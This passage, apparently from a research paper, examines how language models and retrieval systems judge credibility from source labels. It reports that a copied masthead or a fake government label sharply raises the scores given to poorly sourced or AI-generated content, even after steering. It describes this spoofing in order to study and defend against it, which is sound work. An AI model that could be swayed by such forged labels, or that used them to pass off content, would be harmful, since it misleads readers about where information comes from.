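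A repair that makes a model rely more on track records would also make an invented record more persuasive. Steering reduces the effect of a copied masthead but doesn't eliminate it. On a badly sourced article, using a better-rated outlet's name instead of a tabloid's multiplied the odds of a "credible" judgment by about 330 before steering and by about 31 after.

None of these methods checks whether a page came from the source it names. A retrieval system could partly check this by taking the label from the address it fetched instead of from the page. Copying a newspaper's masthead would then gain nothing, but a site that calls itself the "Boston Times" would still own its address, and someone would have to judge whether it is a newspaper. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave misleading documents falsely elevated source labels, and their system suppressed these less effectively than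 honestly labelled ones because the false labels raised their scores. In the example, a government label raises the AI-generated post's score from 0.24 to 0.72, which puts it above the peer-reviewed paper.
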